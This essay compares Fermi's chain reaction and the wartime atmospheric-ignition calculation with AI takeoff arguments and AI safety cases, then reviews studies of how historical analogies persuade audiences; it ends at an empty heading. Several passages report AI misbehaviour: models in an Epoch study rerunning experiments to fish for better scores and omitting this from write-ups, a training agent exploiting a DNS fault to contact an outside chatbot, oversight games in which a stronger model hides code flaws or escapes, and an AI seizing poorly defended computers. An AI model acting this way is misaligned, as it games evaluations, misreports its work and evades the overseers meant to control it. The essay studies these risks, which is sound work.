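Fermi's k, the multiplication factor, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, so one fission leads to k fissions in the next generation, k² in the generation after that, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is finite:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

This comes to 10 fissions if k is 0.9, 100 if k is 0.99, and about 1,700 if k is 0.9994. A few uranium nuclei are always splitting on their own, so a pile with k below 1 settles at a steady level of radiation, and that level is higher the closer k is to 1. If k is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the radiation keeps rising until something lowers k.

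Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) retells how Fermi demonstrated a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction on 2 December 1942. A colleague pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor in stages, and after each pull the neutron counters sped up and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the trace would "climb and continue to climb", which it did.

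### How Fermi found the critical layer

Fermi's team built the pile in layers. A bigger pile has a higher k because fewer neutrons escape from it. Each night the team left an indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), which stayed secret until 1951, lists readings of 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 470 at layer 36 and 12,400 at layer 54.

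Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by each reading. This ratio would have stayed constant if k for an infinitely large pile were exactly 1. Instead it fell from 390 at layer 15 to 9.5 at layer 54, and the curve extrapolated to zero at about layer 56, where the reading would grow without limit. Well before then, the team inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and they stopped building at layer 57. With all the cadmium removed, k was about 1.0006.

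The team had also measured k in small test piles beforehand, but those measurements were too low. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. The full height would have been about 76 layers. If each extra layer had added about 0.0006 to k, as the last one did, the finished pile would have had a k of roughly 1.01 without its cadmium.

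### Why the pile doubled in minutes

After n generations, one fission becomes 1.0006ⁿ fissions, so doubling takes ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0006, or about 1,155 generations. Yudkowsky gives the doubling time as two minutes, which implies about 0.1 seconds per generation.

Fermi reported that the intensity doubled about every minute and that the "relaxation time" was about two minutes. Physicists normally use that term for the time it takes to grow by a factor of 2.718, but Smyth's account defines it as the doubling time, which may be the source of the popular two-minute doubling figure. Growth by a factor of 2.718 in two minutes means doubling in 83 seconds, with each generation taking about 0.07 seconds.

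Either figure is very slow for neutrons. Most neutrons are "prompt", which means that they leave the nucleus as it splits. In the example in DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), a training handbook from the American energy department, a prompt neutron takes 0.00005 seconds to complete a generation. But 0.65% of the neutrons are "delayed", and come from fragments that take 12.5 seconds on average to release them. The average generation time is then:

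0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.081 seconds

Nearly all of this comes from the delayed neutrons, although fewer than one neutron in 150 is delayed. Fermi's pile could not have sustained a chain reaction without them, since k for the prompt neutrons alone was only 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994.

Once k passes about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. A training page from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, gives the example of a reactor with a k of 1.012 and a generation time of 0.00006 seconds. Without delayed neutrons, its power would rise more than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and nearly 500 million times in a tenth of a second. A real reactor would heat up and change, or break, before its power rose that far, but nobody could push a rod back in that quickly.

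Pulling the rod out further could not have taken the pile to this second threshold, because k was only 1.0006 with every strip of cadmium removed. *If Anyone Builds It*'s "The Tale of Chicago Pile-1" nevertheless presents Fermi as showing restraint because he knew about the threshold and did not order the rod out any further. The danger was in adding more layers, and the team had used foil readings to determine when to stop. They also knew about delayed neutrons. Smyth reports that by May 1942, physicists in Chicago had bombarded uranium oxide, switched off the source and timed the neutrons that kept coming out. They put the delayed share at 1%, about 50% above the modern figure. This error made the safety margin look wider than it was, but Fermi's pile stayed far inside the true margin.

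Passing the second threshold is not enough to produce an atomic bomb. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction* (Frisch, 1945) describes experiments at Los Alamos in which a slug of uranium fell through a nearly critical assembly. For about a hundredth of a second, prompt neutrons alone sustained the reaction, multiplying by a factor of up to a trillion. Frisch estimated that if the slug had stuck, the explosion would have equalled a few ounces of high explosive.

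### The claim about AI

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) starts by comparing spending the interest on a bond, which gives steady income, with reinvesting it, which gives exponential growth. Human researchers have improved computers for decades, but their brains have stayed the same. An AI that improved its own methods of thinking would be reinvesting. Yudkowsky expected this process either to "peter out" or to "go FOOM", his term for an extremely rapid rise in ability. He thought a more gradual rise would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

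The simplest version of the claim has the same arithmetic as the pile. Suppose each improvement to an AI leads to k further improvements of equal size. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of about two before the process stops. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth generation alone contains about 117 improvements. Yudkowsky added that a slowly improving AI could cross the threshold of k = 1 by gaining computing power, for example by taking over poorly defended machines on the internet. He compared this to adding uranium, which makes a pile critical without changing how any atom behaves.

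Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, set out three possibilities:

| k | Name | Reason to expect it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | Each equal gain in ability needs exponentially more computing power | AI brings little change |
| Slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and AI joins it as one more contributor | Growth speeds up gradually |
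| Well above 1 without slow steps | Intelligence explosion | Evolution did not need exponentially more effort to improve human brains, and an AI can redesign itself | One AI quickly outgrows everyone else |

A footnote states that he intended no argument by analogy and was only describing a simple process before a more complicated one. If so, the case for an explosion depends on the reasons in the third column, not on the comparison with uranium.

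The pile also weakens the claim that AI progress will either peter out or go FOOM. Its k was above 1, yet the reaction grew slowly enough for people to watch the pen move and stop it. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* made a similar point about the equation for compound growth, which allows any rate, and asked why Yudkowsky did not estimate the rate. Yudkowsky's reply to such objections was that human timescales are a tiny part of the possible range, like liveable temperatures in the universe, so AI progress would probably fall outside them. This would be persuasive if the speed of AI progress were a random draw from everything physically possible. But another commenter, Phil, pointed out that AI research begins on a human timescale because humans do the work.

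### Whether the mechanism carries over

A good analogy needs a causal link, and in uranium that link is very clear. Each fission releases neutrons like those of any other, and the supply of unsplit nuclei hardly changes during a short run. Yudkowsky conceded in 2008 that AI has no such regularity, since nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He suggested looking at the AI as a whole and asking what its "average neutron multiplication factor" is.

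The average may fall as research goes on, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines a standard economic model in which AI does the research and A is its efficiency. If the amount of computing power is fixed, the speed of progress is proportional to A raised to the power r, where:

r = 1 + λ − β

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and growth is faster than exponential. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. Growth still continues in that case, whereas the chain reaction in a pile dies out when k is below 1. Efficiency is also easier to measure than intelligence, for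 which researchers have no agreed scale.

The essay's main argument concerns generation time, a term also used in reactor physics. In an old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes two years to double its own speed, then one year, then six months, and so on, so its speed becomes infinite after four years. That requires the time for a research cycle to shrink to zero. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, growth can never become infinite by a fixed date, however much each cycle adds. This is only partly reassuring, because growth can still be faster than exponential.

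Experiments, chip production and human checking all lengthen the cycle. A ten-day cycle might include four days of designing and coding, five of experiments and one of human checking. If AI did the designing and coding a hundred times faster, the cycle would still take just over six days, so research would go only 1.7 times as fast. The slow steps limit the speed of research, much as delayed neutrons limit how fast the chain reaction grows in a reactor.

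The analogy is imperfect. A reaction with enough prompt neutrons can continue without the delayed ones, but a researcher who needs an experiment's result has to wait for it. Some improvements take much less waiting, though. Changing the software around a model is quicker than training a new model, and far quicker than building a chip factory. An AI could therefore have its own version of the second threshold if the quick improvements could sustain one another without the slow ones. Another difference is that people can skip a check to save time, while nobody can hurry a delayed neutron. Yudkowsky also pointed out that uranium bricks do not push the control rod back out, as an AI with goals of its own might.

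### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson debated these questions with Yudkowsky in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson's view as being that AI would resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention made others possible. Yudkowsky placed this view in the middle row of the table, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Hanson's view still allows for rapid change. He thought the world economy might come to double in between a month and a year, but without any single AI leaving everyone else behind.

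Hanson also objected that loops of self-improvement are nothing new. In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help it make better tools, and asked why anyone should expect it to take over the economy. Real toolmakers have used their own products for centuries without doing so. Yudkowsky answered, and repeated in 2013, that none of those inventors could use the profits to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite their mental algorithms.

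Other critics said that computers already helped to design computers. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) answered by asking how much chip progress would slow down if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018. He admitted that he did not know. This is a good test because it measures how much output changes when only the tools change. An AI company could run a version of it today by giving some of its researchers last year's models.

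Hanson also held that we should trust theories that have worked on familiar cases before we trust new ones made for a distant future. A reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* thought Hanson was the one in Fermi's position, because he was applying an established body of theory. Another reader replied that Fermi had a precise mechanism and could check its predictions. This second reader seems right that Hanson, by contrast, was drawing a rough line through a few historical events, and that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model either.

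So far, events look more like what Hanson described. Several companies are nearly tied for the lead, and people and AI do the research together. But Yudkowsky expected the real takeoff only once AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, so this does not refute him.

### Measurements from 2026

The research group Epoch AI has tested one part of this ability directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to discover a new way of training AI that beat a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the models' gains with those from a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

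On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique gave no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. People therefore had to check everything, which adds a slow step to the loop where automation should remove one.

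The training data of newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human technique, but the models still did not fully match it. Carrying out an idea was evidently a bottleneck too. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, but that progress had been exceptionally fast.

This is one task, and it tested AI working alone. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two unpublished papers, where agents did all the engineering but the papers' own authors rejected the findings. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of six models, including these two newer ones, did Epoch AI's own work tasks to the standard it expects of an employee.

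None of this shows that k is low when people and AI work together. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) argues that AI already automates a major part of AI research and speeds up everyone who does it. The size of AI's contributions also matters, because the simple chain-reaction argument assumes improvements of equal size. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI method that made one piece of chip software at least 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who set the task called the strategy similar to the best human ones but "executed better". By contrast, in a public contest to train a small language model quickly, a deeper idea from human researchers cut the training time by 21%, and other people could then build on it.

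Poor results today show only the limits of present methods, as did the failed chain reaction that reassured Harrington in 1940, and AI is changing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published in November by METR, which tests AI models, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's earlier measure, cited by Import AI, is the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. It rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026.

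A steep curve like this does not show that k is above 1. The neutron count in Fermi's pile rose from 42 to 12,400 while k was below 1, because people kept adding layers. AI companies likewise keep adding chips, money and staff, so AI's abilities would rise for a while even if AI did nothing to improve itself. Fermi could allow for the size of his pile because he knew how the count should grow with the radius. Nobody has an equally reliable rule for how fast AI would improve without its own help.

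## The atmospheric ignition calculation as a precedent for safety requirements

The designers of the atomic bomb used calculations to rule out the possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere. Fermi could approach his chain reaction one layer at a time, but nobody could approach this reaction in steps, because the first sign of it might have been the whole atmosphere burning. People who want AI companies to show that a system is safe before building it often cite the calculation as a precedent, usually adding that the physicists would have stopped if the risk had been above three in a million.

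### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer led a group of theorists considering bomb designs. Edward Teller wanted to use a fission bomb to set off fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. He noticed that either kind of explosion would produce unprecedented heat on Earth, and asked whether nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea might fuse as well. If each heated region then ignited the next, a single test would burn the planet. Ord points out that a secret German test could have done this as easily as an American one.

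Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, immediately doubted that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and he soon found assumptions in Teller's figures that he thought unjustified. Oppenheimer still took the question to his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Further calculations satisfied Teller too. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* discusses a 1991 interview in which Bethe said that the physicist Emil Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

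The Germans had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be certain of controlling a chain reaction, and getting no final answer.

### Energy gained and energy lost

The fullest version of the American argument is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, though some retellings place it six months before. Konopinski and Teller seem to have written an unpublished report on the subject in 1943, so the physicists could probably rely on similar reasoning in 1945.

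LA-602 compares two rates. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, which means that the air has to be extremely hot. Each fusion releases energy that helps to keep it hot. But air at that temperature is also full of loose electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. The surrounding air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The comparison comes down to one ratio:

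safety factor = energy radiated away ÷ energy produced

The fire could spread only if the ratio fell below 1, because above 1 a patch of burning air cools and goes out.

Where the physicists did not know a value, they deliberately chose one that made ignition more likely. They assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electron volts, the yield of one of the more energetic reactions. They also assumed that the target area for a reaction between two nitrogen nuclei was two barns (a barn is roughly the area of a large nucleus), although the measured value for reactions between nitrogen and neutrons peaked at about an eighth of a barn.

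Even on these assumptions the safety factor stayed above 1, but it fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at just over 10 million electron volts. That is more than 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's abstract, which states that only bombs far larger than any under consideration could reach such a temperature. They would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that big, the electrons would also lose energy to light through Compton scattering.

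LA-602 is less confident on its last page. The three physicists could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and they warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world. They wanted more work done because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. Teller had told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity, when their conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was defending the hydrogen bomb at the time, which gave him a reason to make Trinity look riskier.

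The calculation's conclusion that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere was right. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

### Three in a million

The famous threshold of about three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been higher than that, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe denied this in 1976, writing that ignition was impossible and that no such probability had ever been in question.

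The physics supports Bethe. LA-602 compares energy gained with energy lost, which gives a ratio such as 1.6, but it does not convert that ratio into a probability. Doing so would have required the physicists to estimate how likely they were to be wrong, which the report does not attempt. Compton's memoir, published three years before Buck's article, gives no number either. He wrote that the bombs must never be made unless the theorists firmly concluded that the weapons could not explode the air or the sea. Compton may have offered Buck a figure as an illustration, or she may have misunderstood him.

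The number has changed in later retellings. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call the story "apocryphal" and give the figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵ (thirty in a million). The Ukrainian site dev.ua gives "slightly less than 1 in 3 million". The first figure is about ninety times the second. Some retellings also present Buck's threshold as an estimate that Compton calculated.

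A limit of three in a million is less cautious than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so it amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone not yet born. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can refuse, but almost no one outside the bomb project could consent to or refuse the ignition risk, because they didn't know about it.

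### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected about 6 megatons (Ord gives 5) and got 15. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as inert. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The explosion spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

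Ord thinks this should lower our trust in the ignition calculation. The Bravo designers had spent longer on their problem and knew more about fusion, yet they made a serious mistake. For a danger to all of humanity, he would want the chance of a major error in the calculation to be below 1%, and he doubts that the wartime physicists could have promised that. Ord and two colleagues had set out the reasoning in 2010:

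P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose that ignition is impossible if the argument is sound, that the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the chance of ignition is one in a thousand. The overall chance of ignition is then 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million, which is about three times Buck's limit. Bethe could reasonably have replied that one in a thousand is far too high, since an error would also have had to outweigh all the exaggerated assumptions.

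Two cases are too few to estimate how often such calculations fail. Even if they had been chosen at random, one error in two would be statistically compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. They were not chosen at random, since Bravo is famous for having gone wrong. The calculations also had different purposes. The Bravo designers wanted the most likely yield, whereas LA-602 was meant to set an upper limit on the danger. An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of 2.5, would have exceeded LA-602's safety factor of 1.6, but that safety factor applied only at a temperature that no bomb of the time could reach.

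Bravo is better evidence about the mistake of leaving out a reaction altogether, as its designers did. Exaggerating the known reactions gives limited protection against a missed one, so the sentence about a "less simple mode of burning" matters more than the safety factor of 1.6.

Ord's practical suggestions are sound even if Bravo proves little. Wartime secrecy ruled out the external review that an ordinary academic paper gets, and the reviewers all wanted the bomb to work. He suggests that a second team could have analysed the problem independently, and that a "red team" could have made the strongest case for not proceeding, including the argument that even a small remaining chance of ignition was too much.

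### A Compton constant for AI

In May 2025 the MIT physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark called on AI companies to follow the example of the physicists who calculated the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He wants companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of superintelligence. PC Gamer quotes him telling them, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark had made a calculation similar to the physicists' and found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

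The term comes from the paper by Engels, Tegmark and colleagues. They note that American rules require a reactor to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage each year, and they want a comparable requirement for AI. They have language models play games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. In one game, the stronger model hides a flaw in a computer program and the weaker one looks for it. In another, the stronger model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and a third model judges whether it escaped.

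They rate the players as chess federations do and extrapolate to a larger gap in ability. Their estimates allow for a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates for oversight were 51.7% in a debating game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden flaws and 9.4% for the escape. Even the debating result is weak, since a judge who guesses is right half the time.

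Oversight therefore fails about 90% of the time in three of the four games, close to Tegmark's figure. But the paper warns that escaping in a game is very different from escaping in reality, and describes its framework as a possible way to estimate the Compton constant once someone has tried it in realistic settings. Nobody has yet calculated the constant the way Konopinski calculated a safety factor.

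The comparison still looks bad for AI developers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AI researchers publicly acknowledged a non-zero chance that AI would kill off humanity within a decade. Engels and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–20% chance of loss of control. Ten per cent is more than 30,000 times Buck's threshold. On this view, AI companies in peacetime have not come near the safety standard that physicists set during a world war.

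That comparison gives the physicists too much credit for their procedure, since they probably had no numerical limit and nobody outside checked their work. It also compares a personal judgement with a number that Compton may never have used. But the physicists did have a good theory and a precise question. They understood how charged particles repel each other and radiate, and they needed to know only whether hot air gains energy faster than it loses it. Teller and Bethe disagreed at first but came to agree because both accepted the same equations. AI researchers have no such equations, so when LeCun and Hinton disagree about the danger, neither can point to an error in the other's calculation.

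Pessimistic assumptions are also less useful for AI. LA-602 could assume the worst about nitrogen and still get a reassuring answer, because physics limits how reactive nitrogen can be. If we assume the worst about a superintelligence's abilities and aims, the answer is always disaster. Teller made a related point in the letter to Fermi, writing that the danger of the hydrogen bomb "does not lie in physical nature but in human behavior".

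The risk from AI can also accumulate with each new system, because a new model can behave differently from the last one. If each system carries an independent risk p of losing control, the chance of still having control after n systems is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10%, this falls below one half at the seventh system. The ignition risk did not accumulate this way, because if ignition was physically impossible at Trinity, it was also impossible at every later test of the same kind.

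These differences weaken the demand for a number, but they do not show that AI is safe enough to build. The standard in Compton's memoir was a firm conclusion that the disaster could not happen. If nobody can reach such a conclusion about superintelligence, building it would violate that standard. Compton's recollection of adopting so strict a rule in 1942 does not settle whether to adopt it for AI.

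### Safety cases

Some AI companies are now working towards a less ambitious requirement, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, which need not produce a single probability. LA-602 was close to being a safety case, since it made a claim, listed its assumptions and stated its weak points, though this version could not have informed the decision about Trinity.

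OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, continue only with structured safety documents. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity appears at each level of ability.

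Two months later OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI does not think it can yet prevent harm by alignment alone, meaning by training a model to behave as its developers intend. During training it therefore relies mainly on confining and monitoring models. Each model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release. If the evidence falls short, the company may halt training or withhold the model.

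This procedure is more explicit than any we know of from 1945, but the argument behind it is weaker. LA-602 argued that the disaster could not start, while OpenAI argues that if one safeguard fails, another will probably catch the problem. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their confinement. This resembles Ord's red team, except that nobody has the job of arguing against going ahead. An internal group reviews some of the decisions, a board committee oversees them, and outsiders test the most capable models before public release.

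The safeguards were needed on 20 September 2026, when an AI agent in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October and added two further barriers. Engineers in most industries improve safety by learning from small failures like this one. Engels and colleagues warn that we may get only one chance to control the first superhuman systems. If they are right, a record of catching small failures in time will not be enough.

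## What historical comparisons do to an audience

People who tell stories about Rutherford, Fermi's pile or the ignition calculation usually want to change what their listeners think or do. A story might hold listeners' attention, make them more worried, help them understand a danger, or lead them to support a policy. It can have one of these effects without the others. Someone can find a film about Hiroshima gripping and learn nothing about AI, or become very worried about AI and still oppose every proposal to regulate it. Most experiments measure only one or two of these effects, and most concern wars, crime or chemical plants rather than AI.

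### Reminders that people do not notice

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich found that an unstated historical comparison can affect people's advice. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he gave 42 political science students an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a weaker one. Some read a version with irrelevant reminders of the Second World War, in which refugees fled in boxcars and officials held a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read a version with reminders of Vietnam, in which the refugees fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state during that war. The first group recommended a more forceful response, although they did not think the crisis was any more like the Second World War than the second group did.

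Experience does not seem to prevent this. In the same paper, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players more highly if the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position.

These samples are very small. Even if 42 students were split evenly between just two versions, each version would have only 21 readers. With groups that size, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is a large effect in psychology. Small studies that do detect an effect therefore tend to overestimate its size.

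Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, tested a similar idea using real events, in four experiments with 1,282 people. In the first two, participants read that the Second World War broke out partly because the Allies had been too harsh on Germany at Versailles in 1919, or partly because they had been too soft at Munich in 1938. Participants then read an invented newspaper article that described the American approach to the nuclear agreement with Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory, and divided 100% among three possible outcomes, including a military nuclear programme. If people apply lessons from history, those who had read about Munich should have been more pessimistic about a conciliatory approach, and those who had read about Versailles about an uncompromising one.

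Neither experiment showed this pattern overall. It appeared only among participants who said they knew and cared little about the news, and it was weak even among them in the second experiment. Better-informed participants in that experiment tended, if anything, to predict the opposite of what the lesson implied.

The third experiment concerned Italy's part in the military campaign against Islamic State. Some participants read that American air strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998 had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, and others read that the strikes had prevented a worse attack. Ghilani and colleagues report that the first group expected less success from the Italian campaign. But in their table of unadjusted averages the first group expected more success, which weakens the result despite its p-value of 0.006. The fourth experiment, which compared Catalonia's referendum on independence with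 Kosovo's, found no effect.

Across all four experiments combined, the effect was 0.08 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At that size, if we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had read the gloomier lesson would make the gloomier prediction about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the lesson had no effect. For people one standard deviation below average in knowledge, the effect was 0.24, which raises the figure to about 57%. However, this larger effect is not quite distinguishable from zero when the analysis allows the true effect to differ between experiments.

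Gilovich's students were advising on an invented country they knew nothing else about. Most people know little about AI, so the result for less-informed participants may be more relevant. It suggests that stories about physics will have more influence on policymakers who are new to AI than on machine-learning researchers, the intended audience for the passage about Fermi's pile in the *AI safety arguments competition*.

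### Giving everyone a part

People who accept a comparison usually fill in the rest of it themselves. In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) surveyed psychology students in Los Angeles on 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the Gulf War began. They asked the students to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler and to match the other people and countries in the Gulf crisis with those of the Second World War.

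The American president, George Bush, could be matched with Churchill, who opposed Hitler early, or with Roosevelt, who led the same country as Bush. The United States could be matched with Britain or with its earlier self. Of the 42 students who gave usable answers, 21 matched Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with itself, and 13 matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. Only eight matched Bush with the leader of one country and the United States with another. The choice also affected other matches. Among students who found a match for Saudi Arabia, half of those who had matched the United States with itself chose Britain. None of those who had matched the United States with Britain did so, and most of them chose France.

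In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but emphasising different people and countries. Two were written to make students separate a leader from his country, for example by praising Churchill personally and the United States as a nation. Of the 50 students who gave clear answers, 88% still kept leaders and countries together. But the histories did affect which leader students chose, so a speaker can influence that choice by selecting which true facts to tell.

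Spellman and Holyoak wrote that it would be only a slight exaggeration to say that the United States "went to war over an analogy". Their experiments tested how students understood the comparison with Hitler, not whether it persuaded them, since the students had to assume it whether or not they agreed. The results suggest that someone who hears that AI is like the atomic bomb will look for counterparts to Roosevelt, Oppenheimer and perhaps Nazi Germany. A speaker who uses the comparison only to show that experts can be wrong may therefore also lead listeners to wonder which country is the enemy.

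Many listeners also don't know enough history to do this. Of the 122 students who attempted the first task, 41 found no match for Bush, the United States or both. This is probably less of a problem for comparisons with Hiroshima than for comparisons with Szilard's patent or LA-602.

### Which came first, the comparison or the opinion

People often choose a comparison because it fits what they already believe. During the Iraq War, Schuman and Corning asked Americans whether Vietnam or the Second World War was the better comparison. Among Democrats, 84% chose Vietnam, compared with 41% of Republicans and 72% of everyone else. Democrats were already much more likely to oppose the war, so the survey does not show that thinking about Vietnam turned anyone against the war. Similarly, if a survey finds that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons are more worried about AI, their worry may have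 led them to the comparison.

An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning comparisons at random. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three such experiments with 4,444 Americans. Participants read about an invented crisis in 2030 and the president's response. In one version, China invaded Taiwan and the president proposed a strong military response. Some participants also read that he had justified it by recalling Munich. Other versions paired a Chinese base in Panama with the Cuban missile crisis, and mass killings in Myanmar with the war in Bosnia.

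On average, the historical comparison raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. Both Democrats and Republicans generally responded to it. This does not contradict the Iraq survey, because participants heard only one comparison from one speaker, whereas in a real debate about Taiwan somebody would soon bring up Vietnam or Iraq.

The 7.4 points also include the effect of giving any reason at all, because the president in the control group gave none. The third experiment used the Taiwan crisis again and added two other reasons: the president's gut feeling that China would go on to seize more land, and the same judgment from experts in the defence and state departments. The Munich comparison persuaded more people than the gut feeling did, but the experiment detected no difference between Munich and the experts. A historical comparison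 seems to be no more persuasive than other respectable reasons. Someone who warns about AI by citing 1933 might persuade as many people by citing a panel of scientists.

Blair and colleagues also asked about the president himself. The comparison raised favourable views of his qualities, such as competence, intelligence and knowledge of history, by 14.2 points. It raised the belief that the policy would succeed by 7.8 points and the belief that its benefits outweighed its costs by 5.8. If warnings about AI have a similar effect, a talk about Fermi may improve the audience's opinion of the speaker more than it increases their worry about AI.

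Two comparisons had no detectable effect. In a crisis over Iran's nuclear programme, the president ordered a limited strike and cited Vietnam or the Philippine–American War to explain why he had not tried to overthrow the Iranian government. Blair and colleagues suggest that these comparisons failed because they gave people a reason to reject an alternative but no reason to support the policy he chose. They have not yet tested this explanation. If it is right, the fission story may have the same weakness, because it gives people a reason not to ignore AI but no reason to favour any particular law or treaty.

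### Beliefs that change more easily than policies

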